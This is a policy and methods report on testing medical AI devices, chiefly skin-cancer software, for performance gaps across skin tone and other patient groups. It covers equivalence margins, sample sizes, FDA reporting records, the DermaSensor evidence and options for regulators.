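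Calculating the individual typology angle (ITA) from existing images takes little extra work, but it doesn't work well on ordinary photographs. *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2026) used ITA to predict dermatologists' Fitzpatrick labels for 920 patches of skin. The predictions were right 22.9% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common type would have been right 51.3% of the time. Perfect agreement was never likely, because Fitzpatrick type is not a measure of colour, but uneven lighting was a large part of the problem.

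The choice of skin tone scale can also hide a performance gap. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma program on harmless lesions and found that its scores varied more clearly by MST than by Fitzpatrick type, and were higher on average at MST 8 and 9. A new study should therefore rate MST in person, ideally with an instrument reading as a check.

Some people will still have no recorded group, and a developer shouldn't drop them from the analysis. In the London study, women with no stated ethnicity were 7.6% of participants but had about 11% of the cancers. They were one of two groups in which screening with AI found a smaller share of cancers than screening by people alone, although chance could explain the difference. Reporting "not recorded" as a separate group lets readers see such patterns.

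### Choosing the measure

The most useful measure depends on what people do with the product's output. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, work through several hospital examples. Hospitals use a readmission risk score to choose who gets extra help after going home, so Roy et al. prioritize the share of high-risk patients it misses. A sepsis alarm can also save lives by missing fewer patients, but staff start to ignore it if it sounds too often. For the alarm, the paper therefore compares missed cases at a fixed alarm rate.

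Doctors may read a patient's estimated risk of dying in hospital before discussing with the family how far treatment should go. For this use, calibration matters most, which means that the stated risks match what happens. If a score is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk will die. Developers should show calibration across the range of scores in each group, because an average can hide a range in which the score is badly wrong.

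AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it is mainly useful for finding the cause of a gap. If two groups have similar AUROCs but different error rates, the decision threshold is the likely cause, as in the chest X-ray models. In simulated data, Roy and colleagues narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs by giving each group its own threshold, but in only 19 by recalibrating the scores within each group. STANDING Together asks developers to disclose such adjustments but does not endorse them.

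A product can be fair even if the share of positive results differs between groups. Anterior, a health AI company, makes software that reviews requests for insurers to cover treatment. Its paper *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) compares error rates instead of approval rates because groups can differ in how many people qualify for a treatment.

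Predictive values are also unsuitable for a pass mark because they depend on how common the disease is. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't. In this example, a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
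| People with cancer | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Cancers flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 180 (50%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
| Negative predictive value | 810 of 820 (98.8%) | 882 of 884 (99.8%) |

A positive result is three times as likely to be right in Group A as in the other group, although the program makes errors at the same rate in both. Equalizing the positive predictive values would make the program's sensitivity or specificity unequal.

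*Automatic acromegaly detection using deep learning on hand images* describes a program that looks for acromegaly, a hormonal disorder, in photographs of hands. Its sensitivity was 89% at one hospital and 90% at another, but its positive predictive values were 44% and 93%. The published figures imply that roughly 11% of the people tested at the first hospital had the disorder, compared with 75% at the second.

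Patients and doctors still need predictive values, because they want to know what a positive result means for them. A report can include these values, calculated from sensitivity and specificity for the disease rates clinics are likely to see. The pass mark should apply to sensitivity and specificity.

### Gaps that mislead

A performance gap between groups is easy to misread, even with the right measure. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups if the groups themselves differ.

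Suppose a program finds 95% of obvious melanomas and 70% of borderline ones in every patient group. If 80% of melanomas are obvious in Group A but only 40% are in Group B, the program's sensitivity is 90% in Group A and 80% in Group B. The 10-point gap comes entirely from the mix of cases.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a weighted comparison alongside the ordinary one. The analyst gives some patients in the comparison population more weight so that the population's patient mix matches the group's. In this example, giving Group A the same mix as Group B lowers Group A's sensitivity to 80%, and the gap disappears.

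But weighting can also hide a flaw in a program. If this program does poorly on borderline melanomas because its developer collected too few examples, the weighted gap would still be zero, even though the program misses 20% of melanomas in Group B and 10% in Group A. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot separate gaps caused by a poorly fitted model from gaps that even the best model would have.

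The analyst also has to know what to adjust for. Adjusting for patients' characteristics fully explains a performance gap between groups only if those characteristics relate to the disease in the same way in every group. Adjusting for the diagnosis fully explains the gap only if the disease looks the same in every group and the program doesn't use group membership. If a skin cancer looks different on dark skin, neither adjustment will reliably account for the gap.

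Equal results can be misleading too, particularly when the test data leave people out. If doctors biopsied lesions on dark skin only when they looked very suspicious, a study of biopsied lesions would contain mostly cancers that are easy to recognize from that group, and the program would seem to work better on dark skin than it does. Weighting cannot correct this unless the analyst knows how doctors chose the patients.

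It therefore makes sense to apply the pass mark to the unadjusted gap, because patients experience every error, whatever its cause. A developer can use the weighted comparison to argue that a gap reflects harder cases, but should have to state its assumptions.

### Setting the margin

When a study finds no statistically significant difference between two groups, this means only that it did not find clear evidence of a difference, possibly because it was too small. Many studies treat such a result as a sign that the groups are equal, and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* notes that this mistake persists despite repeated warnings.

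In the table of predictive values above, the program found 90 of 100 cancers in Group A and 18 of 20 in Group B, so the measured gap is zero. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 10 points better in Group B to 21 points worse, so the study can't rule out a serious problem. A very large study has the opposite weakness, because with 20,000 cancers in each group, even a one-point gap would be statistically significant.

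*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends equivalence testing, among other remedies. The FDA's oximeter draft uses this method, in which the whole confidence interval has to be inside the margin. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) adopts equivalence testing as a compliance rule.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a less strict audit, which certifies a model as fair if the confidence interval for the disparity contains zero. Testing fewer people widens that interval, so a biased model is more likely to pass when its developer uses a small sample.

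*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the right test depends on who is running it. An outside auditor trying to show that a product is unfair should have to prove that the gap exceeds the margin, while a company trying to show that its own product is fair should have to prove that the gap is within it. A manufacturer applying for permission to sell is in the company's position.

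No formula can determine how large the margin should be, but converting percentage points into numbers of patients helps. For every 10,000 people tested, a sensitivity 5 points lower means 10 more missed cancers if 2% of them have cancer, and 50 more if 10% do. The regulator can then ask doctors and patients how many more missed cancers they would accept, given the product's benefits.

The tolerance can also be based on current care. Singh and colleagues suggest using the disparity that already exists without the product. The London breast-screening study made a related comparison, between two human readers and one human reader paired with AI. It set a margin of 5 points, and the AI arm's overall sensitivity was 1.2 points higher. Because both arms examined the same mammograms, such a study needs fewer patients than a comparison between different groups of people. It shows whether introducing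 AI makes care worse for a group, but it would not reveal a gap between groups that exists in both arms.

Basing the margin on the product's own past results is riskier. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports a test of an updated program for diagnosing a lung disease. The developers fixed a 10-point margin in advance, based on the lower confidence limit of the earlier version's performance. Fixing the margin in advance is good practice, but a small first study has a wide confidence interval, so this approach can make the new test easier to pass when the earlier evidence is weak.

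### How many patients the test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate for a group depends mainly on how many people in the group have the disease. A study with thousands of dark-skinned participants can still have very few cancers among them.

Finding 18 of the 20 cancers gives a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 70% to 97%. The Wilson method suits small samples. The simplest textbook formula gives 77% to 103%, but sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. A regulator should therefore name the method it expects.

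Measuring sensitivity in one group takes fewer patients than comparing it between two groups. Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs 139 people with tuberculosis of each sex to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. If 10% of those tested have the disease, the study must test about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. Walston and colleagues suspect that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined are too small.

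To show that sensitivity is no more than 5 points worse in one group than in another, the study needs about four times as many cases. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (margin − true gap)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true sensitivities. The value 1.96 limits the chance of passing a product whose gap equals the margin to 2.5%, and 0.84 gives an acceptable product an 80% chance of passing. With a sensitivity of 90% in both groups and a margin of 0.05, the result is 7.85 × 0.18 / 0.0025, or about 565 cancers in each group. If 2% of people tested have cancer, the developer has to test about 28,000 people from each group.

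| True sensitivities | Margin | Cancers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 10 points | About 140 |
| 90% and 90% | 5 points | About 565 |
| 90% and 90% | 3 points | About 1,570 |
| 90% and 88% | 5 points | About 1,700 |

The last row shows that even a small real gap, well within the margin, makes the test much harder to pass. Developers who expect such a gap have a strong reason to improve the product before testing it.

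Adding patients from the larger group can make up for a small number of cancers in the smaller group, but only up to a point. If the smaller group has 300 cancers, the study needs about 4,900 cancers in the larger group. If the smaller group has 282 or fewer, no number in the larger group is enough.

Few existing studies are nearly large enough. In the London study, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. Sensitivity was about 50%, because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to three years later. At that sensitivity, showing that two groups of women are within 5 percentage points of each other would take about 1,570 cancers in each group, but the whole study had 723.

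### Groups that are too small

A developer has several ways to get more information about a small group, and each has a cost.

**Enriched sampling** means deliberately recruiting more people from the group or more people with the disease. It is the most direct remedy and usually the most expensive. The extra cases often come from specialist hospitals, where cancers may be more advanced and easier to recognize. Predictive values from an enriched study also don't apply to ordinary clinics, because the disease is artificially common in the study.

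**Pooling across sites** is cheaper if other hospitals already hold suitable data. But hospitals differ in their patients and equipment, so combining their data can create an apparent performance gap between groups, as happened in Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray study. The analyst should compare groups within each hospital first and then combine the differences.

**Statistical models that borrow strength** pull a small group's result towards the overall result. Suppose the program finds 8 of 10 cancers in a group and 90% overall, and the model gives the overall figure the weight of 40 extra cases, 36 of them found. The estimate for the group becomes (8 + 36)/50, or 88%. This protects against overreacting to two missed cancers, but it can also make a serious problem look mild. If the program found only 6 of the 10, the estimate would still be 84%. A report that uses such a model should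 also print the raw counts.

**Data collected after sale** can eventually cover large numbers of patients in ordinary practice. Until then, patients in the subgroup bear the risk of a product that has not been tested on their group. Missed cases are also hard to count, because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that the program has cleared.

If none of these is enough, the regulator should not treat the group as having passed. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling the group "unresolved" and publishing its size, its confidence interval and the smallest gap the study could have detected. If there is reason to suspect harm, it suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how they relate to group membership. A regulator could also limit the product's approved use until better data are available.

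### Testing many groups at once

If a program works equally well for everyone and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The London researchers did not adjust for this across their 29 subgroups or set a significance level for those results.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each of 20 tests. It prevents most false alarms but also makes real gaps harder to detect. Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the audit reports. That is a reasonable compromise for an exploratory search, since the developer will check the findings again.

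When a product has to pass in every group, the regulator doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because adding groups doesn't help a bad product pass. But each added group makes a good product more likely to fail. If a product has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent comparisons, its chance of passing all five is only 33%. Raising that to 80% would take about 970 cancers in each group instead of 565. This is another reason to keep the list of groups with pass marks short.

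### A specimen report

The following report is for an invented program that flags possible skin cancers in photographs. The first part gives readers what they need to judge the results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 2.1, for use in general practice with two named phone cameras |
| Study | 16,060 lesions, one per person, from nine clinics that supplied no training data |
| Reference | Biopsy, or 12 months of follow-up without cancer |
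| Skin tone | MST rating in person by two trained raters, missing for 3.5% of people |
| Minimum, fixed in advance | Sensitivity above 80% in each MST group |
| Margin, fixed in advance | Sensitivity and specificity less than 5 points worse than in MST 1–4 |
| Burden of proof | The whole 95% interval must meet the criterion |

The second part gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive gap means that sensitivity is lower than in MST 1–4.

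| Group | Cancers found | Sensitivity | Specificity | Gap in sensitivity (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,404 of 1,560 | 90% (88 to 91) | 79% (79 to 80) | – | – |
| MST 1–4 | 637 of 700 | 91% (89 to 93) | 80% (79 to 81) | Comparison group | Minimum met |
| MST 5–7 | 543 of 600 | 91% (88 to 93) | 79% (78 to 80) | 0.5 (−2.7 to 3.7) | Minimum and margin met |
| MST 8–10 | 174 of 200 | 87% (82 to 91) | 78% (76 to 79) | 4.0 (−0.6 to 9.7) | Minimum met, margin not met |
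| Skin tone not recorded | 50 of 60 | 83% (72 to 91) | 78% (74 to 81) | 8 (0 to 19) | Unresolved |
| Women over 65 with MST 8–10 (exploratory) | 18 of 20 | 90% (70 to 97) | 75% (69 to 80) | 1 (−7 to 21) | Unresolved |

The program fails because of its sensitivity in the MST 8–10 group. The measured gap is under 5 points and not statistically significant, but the true gap could be as large as 9.7 points. Specificity in the same group is 2 points lower than in MST 1–4 (interval 0.2 to 3.8), a difference that is statistically significant but within the margin.

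If the program works equally well in both groups, the developer could probably show it with a study that includes about 400 cancers in the MST 8–10 group. If the true gap is 4 points, the study would need about 15,000 cancers in each group, so the developer would do better to improve the program.

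## Making subgroup reports a condition of sale in the United States

US law has no general rule requiring manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to produce a report like the specimen above. For most products, the FDA has relied on recommendations, which manufacturers have often ignored. A regulation that took effect in April 2026 goes further for one narrow type of software, and anyone drafting a binding rule will probably start from its text.

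### The record under recommendations

Researchers mostly judge manufacturers' reporting from the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorizes a device. The best-known review covered 692 AI-enabled devices authorized between 1995 and 2023. It found that 3.6% of the summaries reported the study participants' race or ethnicity. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, which cites the same review, adds that 77.9% of the summaries had no demographic information.

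*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reports a similar count for the summaries of the 168 devices authorized in 2024. Race or ethnicity appeared in 15.5% of the summaries and sex in 43.5%. That is a real improvement, but most summaries still left out race and ethnicity.

Knowing who took part in a study is also less useful than knowing how well the device worked for each group. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 devices and found performance results by group in 60. Seventeen had results by race or ethnicity, and one by skin tone.

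A third, wider review, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), examined 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical study for 505 devices, reported that there was none for 218, and were unclear for the other 180. Among the 505 with a reported study, 145 had some information on sex subgroups and 117 on age subgroups.

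| Review | Devices | Item in the public summary | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of 692 devices | 1995 to 2023 | Participants' race or ethnicity | 3.6% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 2024 only | Participants' race or ethnicity | 15.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2023 | Performance for any subgroup | 8.7% |
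| Lin and colleagues | To July 2023 | Performance by race or ethnicity | 2.5% |
| Windecker and colleagues | To August 2024 | Information on sex subgroups | 16% |
| Windecker and colleagues | To August 2024 | Information on age subgroups | 13% |

The percentages depend on how researchers read the summaries. Lin and colleagues found demographic characteristics in only 4.5% of the summaries they read, whereas the review of 692 devices, which covered nearly the same products, found some in about 22%. The record is poor by any plausible count, but it is improving. Lin and colleagues found results for some subgroup for 2.5% of the earlier devices and 19.3% of those from 2021 onwards.

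Many summaries lack basic facts needed to judge a subgroup result. In the same study, 82% of summaries omitted the number of test sites, 53% the sample size and 76% the device's sensitivity. Evidence on patients' health is even scarcer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counted registered trials in 2026 and found them for 34 devices, including 3 of the 1,059 in radiology.

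The FDA may have seen results that a public summary leaves out. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, point out that a manufacturer's submission, the FDA's review of it and the public summary contain different information. For oximeters, the complete files described participants' skin pigmentation far more often than the summaries did. A reporting requirement therefore has to specify where the results must appear, because a hospital may never see results that are required only in the submission.

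Lui and Wang propose expanding the public summary to name the populations that the study covered, underrepresented or left out, and explain why. The summary would also give error rates for each relevant group, with the uncertainty and the criteria that the manufacturer had to meet. It would state who is responsible for dealing with unfair results and how people can seek a remedy. Lui and Wang also warn that extra technical detail can make a summary look complete while leaving readers unable to challenge it. They have not tested this hypothesis, and too much detail is not the most pressing problem when so many summaries lack a sample size.

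The gaps persist partly because the 510(k) comparison with a predicate device does not itself require results by group. In 2024, the typical AI-enabled device that took this route relied on a predicate that had been on the market for 2.2 years, and more than a third of the predicates did not use AI.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA issued guidance on sex-specific data in 2014 and on data by age, race and ethnicity in 2017. It recommended that manufacturers recruit participants who represent the intended patients, check whether results differ between groups, and report what they find. The reviews above show that these sensible recommendations achieved little for AI. Part of the reason may be that the agency wrote them for clinical studies, and many AI-enabled devices came to market without such a study.

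FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a better fit. It recommends that manufacturers analyse performance by subgroup. It also includes an example of a model card (a short, standard description of an AI model and its data, performance and limits) and shows how to place one in a 510(k) summary. According to Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the agency wants the labeling to describe the validation data, performance measures and known limitations.

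If manufacturers filled in such a card for every product, a hospital could answer most of the questions that the summaries now leave open. But progress on the draft has been slow. The FDA had received 48 submissions when comments closed in April 2025, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, and some commenters objected that the draft covered every kind of AI instead of only the advanced kinds. The FDA then gave the final version second-tier priority for fiscal 2026. Taylor reported in October 2026 that the FDA had moved it to the first tier for fiscal 2027.

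In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring the sponsors of certain drug and device studies to send the FDA a diversity action plan that sets enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity and explains how the sponsors will meet them. The requirement applies only to studies that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance on the plans.

The agency published a draft in June 2024. It took the draft off its website in January 2025, after an executive order against diversity programmes, and restored it in February under a court order. The agency missed the June 2025 deadline for a final version, and the FDA's device centre did not include the document in its first tier of final guidances for fiscal 2026. Sponsors are not legally required to submit a plan until the 180 days have passed.

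The plans would do little for AI even if they were in force. They concern who takes part in a study, so they meet only the demand for inclusion. Most AI studies also enrol nobody, because they use existing images or records. Windecker and colleagues could establish the design of 246 studies, and 193 of them (78%) were retrospective in this way.

### A regulation that names skin type

Section 878.1820 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations is the binding example. The FDA created it when moving MelaFind, Nevisense and similar devices from class III to class II. The section covers software that helps doctors trained in skin cancer by analysing the physical properties of skin lesions they have already found suspicious.

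The original June 2022 proposal did not mention skin type. The FDA's advisers then said manufacturers should study every skin phototype, with some flexibility where cancers are rare. They also suggested that the agency list differences in performance between populations as a separate risk. According to the final order in the Federal Register, the FDA instead treated these differences as one cause of false results and added testing and labeling requirements to address them.

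| Subject | What the manufacturer must do | What the regulation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate patients across risk factors, including age, body site and skin phototype | How many patients or cancers each group needs |
| Analysis | Analyse the software's own performance by relevant risk factor | Which groups count as relevant, and which statistical method to use |
| Labeling | Give performance for "all clinically relevant subgroups" | Whether each group's result needs a confidence interval |
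| Disclosure | Describe the training population and any group for which the device may underperform or lacks validation | How little evidence amounts to a lack of validation |

The manufacturer must also show that doctors assess lesions more accurately with the device than without it. For lesions that are likely to spread, such as melanoma, the software's sensitivity must be at least 90%, unless the manufacturer can give a clinical reason for a lower figure. One commenter wanted the whole confidence interval to be above 90%, but the FDA did not include that in the text.

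Manufacturers have to meet these requirements because they cannot sell the device without clearance, and the FDA checks the evidence and labeling against the requirements before granting it. These rules also remove the problem with predicates, because a new product needs results by group whether or not MelaFind and Nevisense had them.

The regulation sets no minimum performance for each group and no non-disparity margin. The program in the earlier example, which finds 95% of cancers on lighter skin, 80% on darker skin and 93.5% overall, could qualify if those cancers were all melanomas and dermatologists did better with the program than without it. The manufacturer would have to print the 80% in the labeling, and a dermatologist who read it could decide not to rely on the program for patients with darker skin.

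Leaving out a margin is defensible for melanoma. Showing that sensitivity is no more than 5 percentage points worse in one group than in another takes about 565 cancers in each group, and melanoma is so rare on dark skin that no manufacturer could find that many in a reasonable time. The FDA also argued that no single study design would suit every device of this type.

The lack of a required number of cases for each group is harder to defend. The test population has to "represent the intended patient population", but a study can meet that requirement with almost no cases of the disease in some groups. Suppose one person in seven has dark skin, and melanoma occurs at the rates that Morales-Forero and colleagues cite, 0.9 per 100,000 on darker skin and 22 on lighter skin. A representative study with 265 melanomas, the number in the Nevisense study, would then include about two on dark skin.

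A manufacturer could report "100% sensitivity (2 of 2)" for the group, or possibly just "100%". Anyone who copies the regulation could easily prevent this by requiring the number of cancers and a confidence interval next to every group's result. Special controls for some radiology software already go further on sample size: they require test data with enough cases from important subsets to estimate performance in each. Their examples of subsets include disease stage and imaging equipment, but not race or skin tone.

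The choice of phototype is another weakness. The FDA explains the term by referring to the Fitzpatrick scale and notes that Fitzpatrick type is itself a risk factor for skin cancer, which is a good reason to record it. But when a device shines light on the skin, its errors are more likely to come from the skin's colour, which the scale measures poorly.

The new duties came with a lighter review. Makers of these devices no longer need premarket approval, so they do not have to describe their manufacturing methods in the application, file the annual reports that come with an approval or get approval for each supplement. The FDA argued that this would bring more devices to patients. Some commenters replied that an inaccurate diagnosis was too serious a risk for class II.

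The exchange may still have been worthwhile for subgroup reporting. Under premarket approval, the FDA can ask each manufacturer for results by group, but only in a private negotiation about one product. Special controls are public and apply to every later product of the type. But the FDA had approved only two devices of this type when it wrote the order, compared with about 1,450 AI-enabled devices in all. The regulation also excludes phone apps for the public and very likely excludes software that keeps learning while in use.

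### DermaSensor's evidence on darker skin

DermaSensor is a similar device for doctors who are not dermatologists, and a separate regulation covers it. The FDA authorized it through the De Novo route in January 2024. Innolitics' *DermaSensor* reproduces the agency's decision summary, which is unusually detailed. The summary includes the raw counts by group, and readers can learn a lot from them.

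The doctor touches a lesion with a handheld probe that sends white light into the skin and records how it scatters. An algorithm then recommends either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". The device is for patients aged 40 and over whose lesions already look suspicious, and it helps the doctor decide whether to refer them to a dermatologist.

The data used to train the algorithm included 8 people with Fitzpatrick skin type V and 3 with type VI, out of 700 whose skin type was recorded. Skin type was missing for another 367 people. The data the company used to tune the algorithm included a further 70 people with type V or VI.

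In the main study, 30 primary care doctors at 22 sites in the United States and Australia enrolled 1,005 people with 1,579 lesions. Every lesion had a biopsy. DermaSensor flagged 214 of the 224 cancers and severely abnormal moles, a sensitivity of 95.5%, compared with 83.0% for the doctors. Its specificity was 20.7%, so it also flagged nearly four in five harmless lesions. The doctors' specificity was 54.2%.

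The overall sensitivity is an average across types of cancer as well as across patients. Sensitivity was about 98% for the two common types, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, and 87.5% for the most dangerous group, melanomas and severely abnormal moles (labeled "melanomas" in the table). That group included only 48 lesions.

| Fitzpatrick type | Melanomas flagged | Sensitivity | Harmless lesions cleared | Specificity |
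|---|---|---|---|---|
| I to III | 32 of 36 | 89% | 131 of 592 | 22% |
| IV to VI | 10 of 12 | 83% | 85 of 321 | 26% |
| All | 42 of 48 | 87.5% | 216 of 913 | 24% |

The gap in sensitivity is about 6 points, but the 95% confidence interval for types IV to VI runs from 13 points better to 34 points worse. In patients with these skin types, the device flagged 74% of the harmless lesions. Flagging 74% of all their lesions at random would have found about 9 of the 12 melanomas, and the device found 10. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether DermaSensor can recognize melanoma in these patients. Among those aged 40 and over, it found 9 of 10 melanomas, which is just as inconclusive.

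The FDA noted that the doctors had found only 8 of the same 12 melanomas, and said this suggested a "margin of safety". A difference of two lesions could easily be due to chance. The device also flagged many more harmless lesions than the doctors did overall, which by itself raises sensitivity.

In a second study, 77 primary care doctors judged images of lesions before and after seeing the device's result. On the 20 melanomas from people with skin types I to III, the doctors' average sensitivity rose from about 72% to 81%. On the 5 from people with types IV and V, it fell from about 56% to 52%, and no melanomas came from people with type VI. The decision summary nevertheless describes an improvement for patients over 40 with types I to VI. Five lesions are too few to show that the device makes doctors worse, but they don't support a claim that it helps.

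Even the 12 melanomas may be weaker evidence about dark skin than they seem. The main study had 128 participants with phototypes V or VI, but only 29 of all 1,005 participants gave a race other than white, so at least 99 of the 128 must have identified as white. Only 7 people in the whole study were Black. Race is also a poor measure of skin colour, but these figures suggest that a phototype quota can be filled mostly by people who tan easily, with very few who have dark skin.

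The FDA used the labeling to warn doctors that there is less data on sensitivity for melanoma in skin types IV to VI, and to advise them to base referrals of suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients mainly on their own clinical concern. This advice is honest, but the FDA allowed sales partly because the device seemed to do better than doctors in this same group.

Refusing authorization would have denied patients a device that found more cancers overall than the doctors did, and most patients with skin cancer have lighter skin. The FDA could also have authorized the device for a narrower use, excluding pigmented lesions in skin types IV to VI until the company had more cases. The warning has almost the same meaning as that exclusion, but a busy doctor can overlook it more easily.

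### Choosing a lever

A regulator that wants results by patient group can recommend them in guidance, require them for a type of device through special controls, withhold clearance from a product that lacks them, or ask Congress to require them by law. These options differ in how binding they are, how quickly they can take effect and how many devices they cover.

| Lever | Force | Speed in practice | Reach |
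|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | None, though reviewers usually follow it | The AI draft is unfinished after 23 months | All AI-enabled devices |
| Special control, by reclassification | Binding | 45 months from proposal to final order for skin lesion software | One existing type |
| Special control, through De Novo | Binding | About a year | One new type, including later products |
| Refusal of clearance | Decisive for the applicant | One review | One product |
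| Statute | Binding on manufacturers and the FDA | Depends on Congress | Whatever Congress specifies |

Guidance covers the most products and can explain methods in detail, but the record on race and ethnicity shows that it achieves little alone. It works best alongside a binding rule, for example by explaining how to record skin tone or calculate an interval.

Refusing clearance is the strongest way to influence a single product, but the FDA needs a legal ground to do it. In a 510(k) review, the agency judges whether a new device is as safe and effective as an older one. Without a written requirement, a reviewer who asks for results by group may have to argue for them with every manufacturer. Other companies also learn little from refusals, which rarely become public.

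Special controls are probably the most practical choice for the FDA, particularly through the De Novo pathway. The agency already writes them when it authorizes a new type of device, and later products that use that device as their predicate must meet them too. Nine AI-enabled devices came to market this way in 2024, after a median review of 372 days. Requiring a table of results by group in each device's special controls would have taken little extra time.

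This approach would miss most current products. The other 159 devices of 2024 went through 510(k) and joined existing types. To cover those, the FDA would have to revise the older regulations one at a time, as it did for skin lesion software. It could start with the types in which errors linked to skin tone, sex or age are both likely and dangerous.

Only Congress can reach every device type at once. In December 2022 it passed a package of laws that added two requirements to what manufacturers submit. One requires the sponsor of a device that can connect to the internet to submit a plan to find and fix security flaws, as the Congressional Research Service describes. This requirement did not depend on new guidance and took effect in March 2023. The other, which requires diversity action plans, depended on a guidance document that the FDA did not finish. A statute on subgroup reporting should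 have its own start date and a short list of required contents, such as the number of cases, sensitivity, specificity and confidence interval for each group.

New reporting duties may be hard to introduce at present. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent approach to some software as "somewhat deregulatory". The agency had also been considering whether to exempt several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review. Special controls would still apply to an exempt device, but the FDA would not check its results by group before it went on sale. About three quarters of AI-enabled devices are for radiology, so these exemptions could undo much of what a new reporting rule achieved.

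### Software the FDA does not review

Of these levers, only a new statute works on software that is not a medical device. Congress drew the boundary in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that advises a health professional can fall outside FDA review if, among other conditions, the professional can independently examine the basis for its advice. Electronic patient records are also outside FDA review, as are programs that only store, transfer or display certain data.

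The independent review condition makes sense for a program that cites a guideline and lists the patient's test results, but it is a weak safeguard against errors that affect some patient groups more than others. A doctor can find the reasoning sound in one case, but a difference in error rates only shows up across many patients. Oximeter users had the same problem, since they could not tell from a single reading that anything was wrong.

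Developers can also influence which side of the boundary their software falls on. A company can often describe similar software as support for a doctor's decision or as a diagnostic tool, and only the second description is sure to bring FDA oversight. The more a subgroup requirement costs, the more reason companies have to choose the first description, which is another argument for keeping the required report short.

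### Generative AI

A chatbot that offers to diagnose or treat patients can meet the definition of a device, but by June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI. It had given a breakthrough designation to one such product, a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. The designation offers closer contact with the agency during development.

According to the FDA's discussion paper of August 2026, testers usually run software on a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs, but a generative system may have too many possible inputs and outputs for that to be practical. The agency is instead considering the competency assessment mentioned earlier, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

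The paper proposes ranking products by risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, from giving information to taking action by itself, and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A regulator could use the same scales to decide how much subgroup evidence to ask for. A program that explains a discharge letter might need only a check that its explanations are equally accurate for different patients. One that adjusts insulin doses without a doctor would have to meet a minimum level of performance in each group and keep the difference between groups within a set margin.

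The paper also suggests that the FDA evaluate the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, rather than the general-purpose model underneath. This suits subgroup testing because the example cases in a prompt can change how well a model judges lesions on dark and light skin. A developer therefore could not rely on another company's published subgroup results for the underlying model.

The benchmark stage would also suit the paired cases described earlier, in which only the patient's background changes, because a developer could run thousands of them before each release. The clinical stage would then have to cover what written cases miss, such as photographs of dark skin.

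None of this is policy yet. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI* stresses that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set expectations for evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI* (2026) predicts that the comments will still influence those expectations. Draft guidance on generative AI is one of the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Reporting results by group will be easier to include in that draft than to add after the first products have become predicates.

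## Keeping the duty alive after sale in the United States

Results reported by group before sale cover only one version of a product and the patients its manufacturer recruited, who may include very few people from a small group. DermaSensor, a handheld device for checking suspicious skin lesions, reached the market after a main study with only 12 melanomas in people with Fitzpatrick types IV to VI. The FDA can order more research after sale, but it needs to write the order so that the manufacturer studies the small group and finishes the work.

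### Why small groups need data from ordinary use

In DermaSensor's main study, patients aged 40 and over with skin types IV to VI had 305 lesions in the melanoma analysis, and 10 of those were melanomas or severely abnormal moles. Walston and colleagues calculate that measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 139 cancers. At the study's rate, the company would have to examine about 4,200 lesions in this group to find that many.

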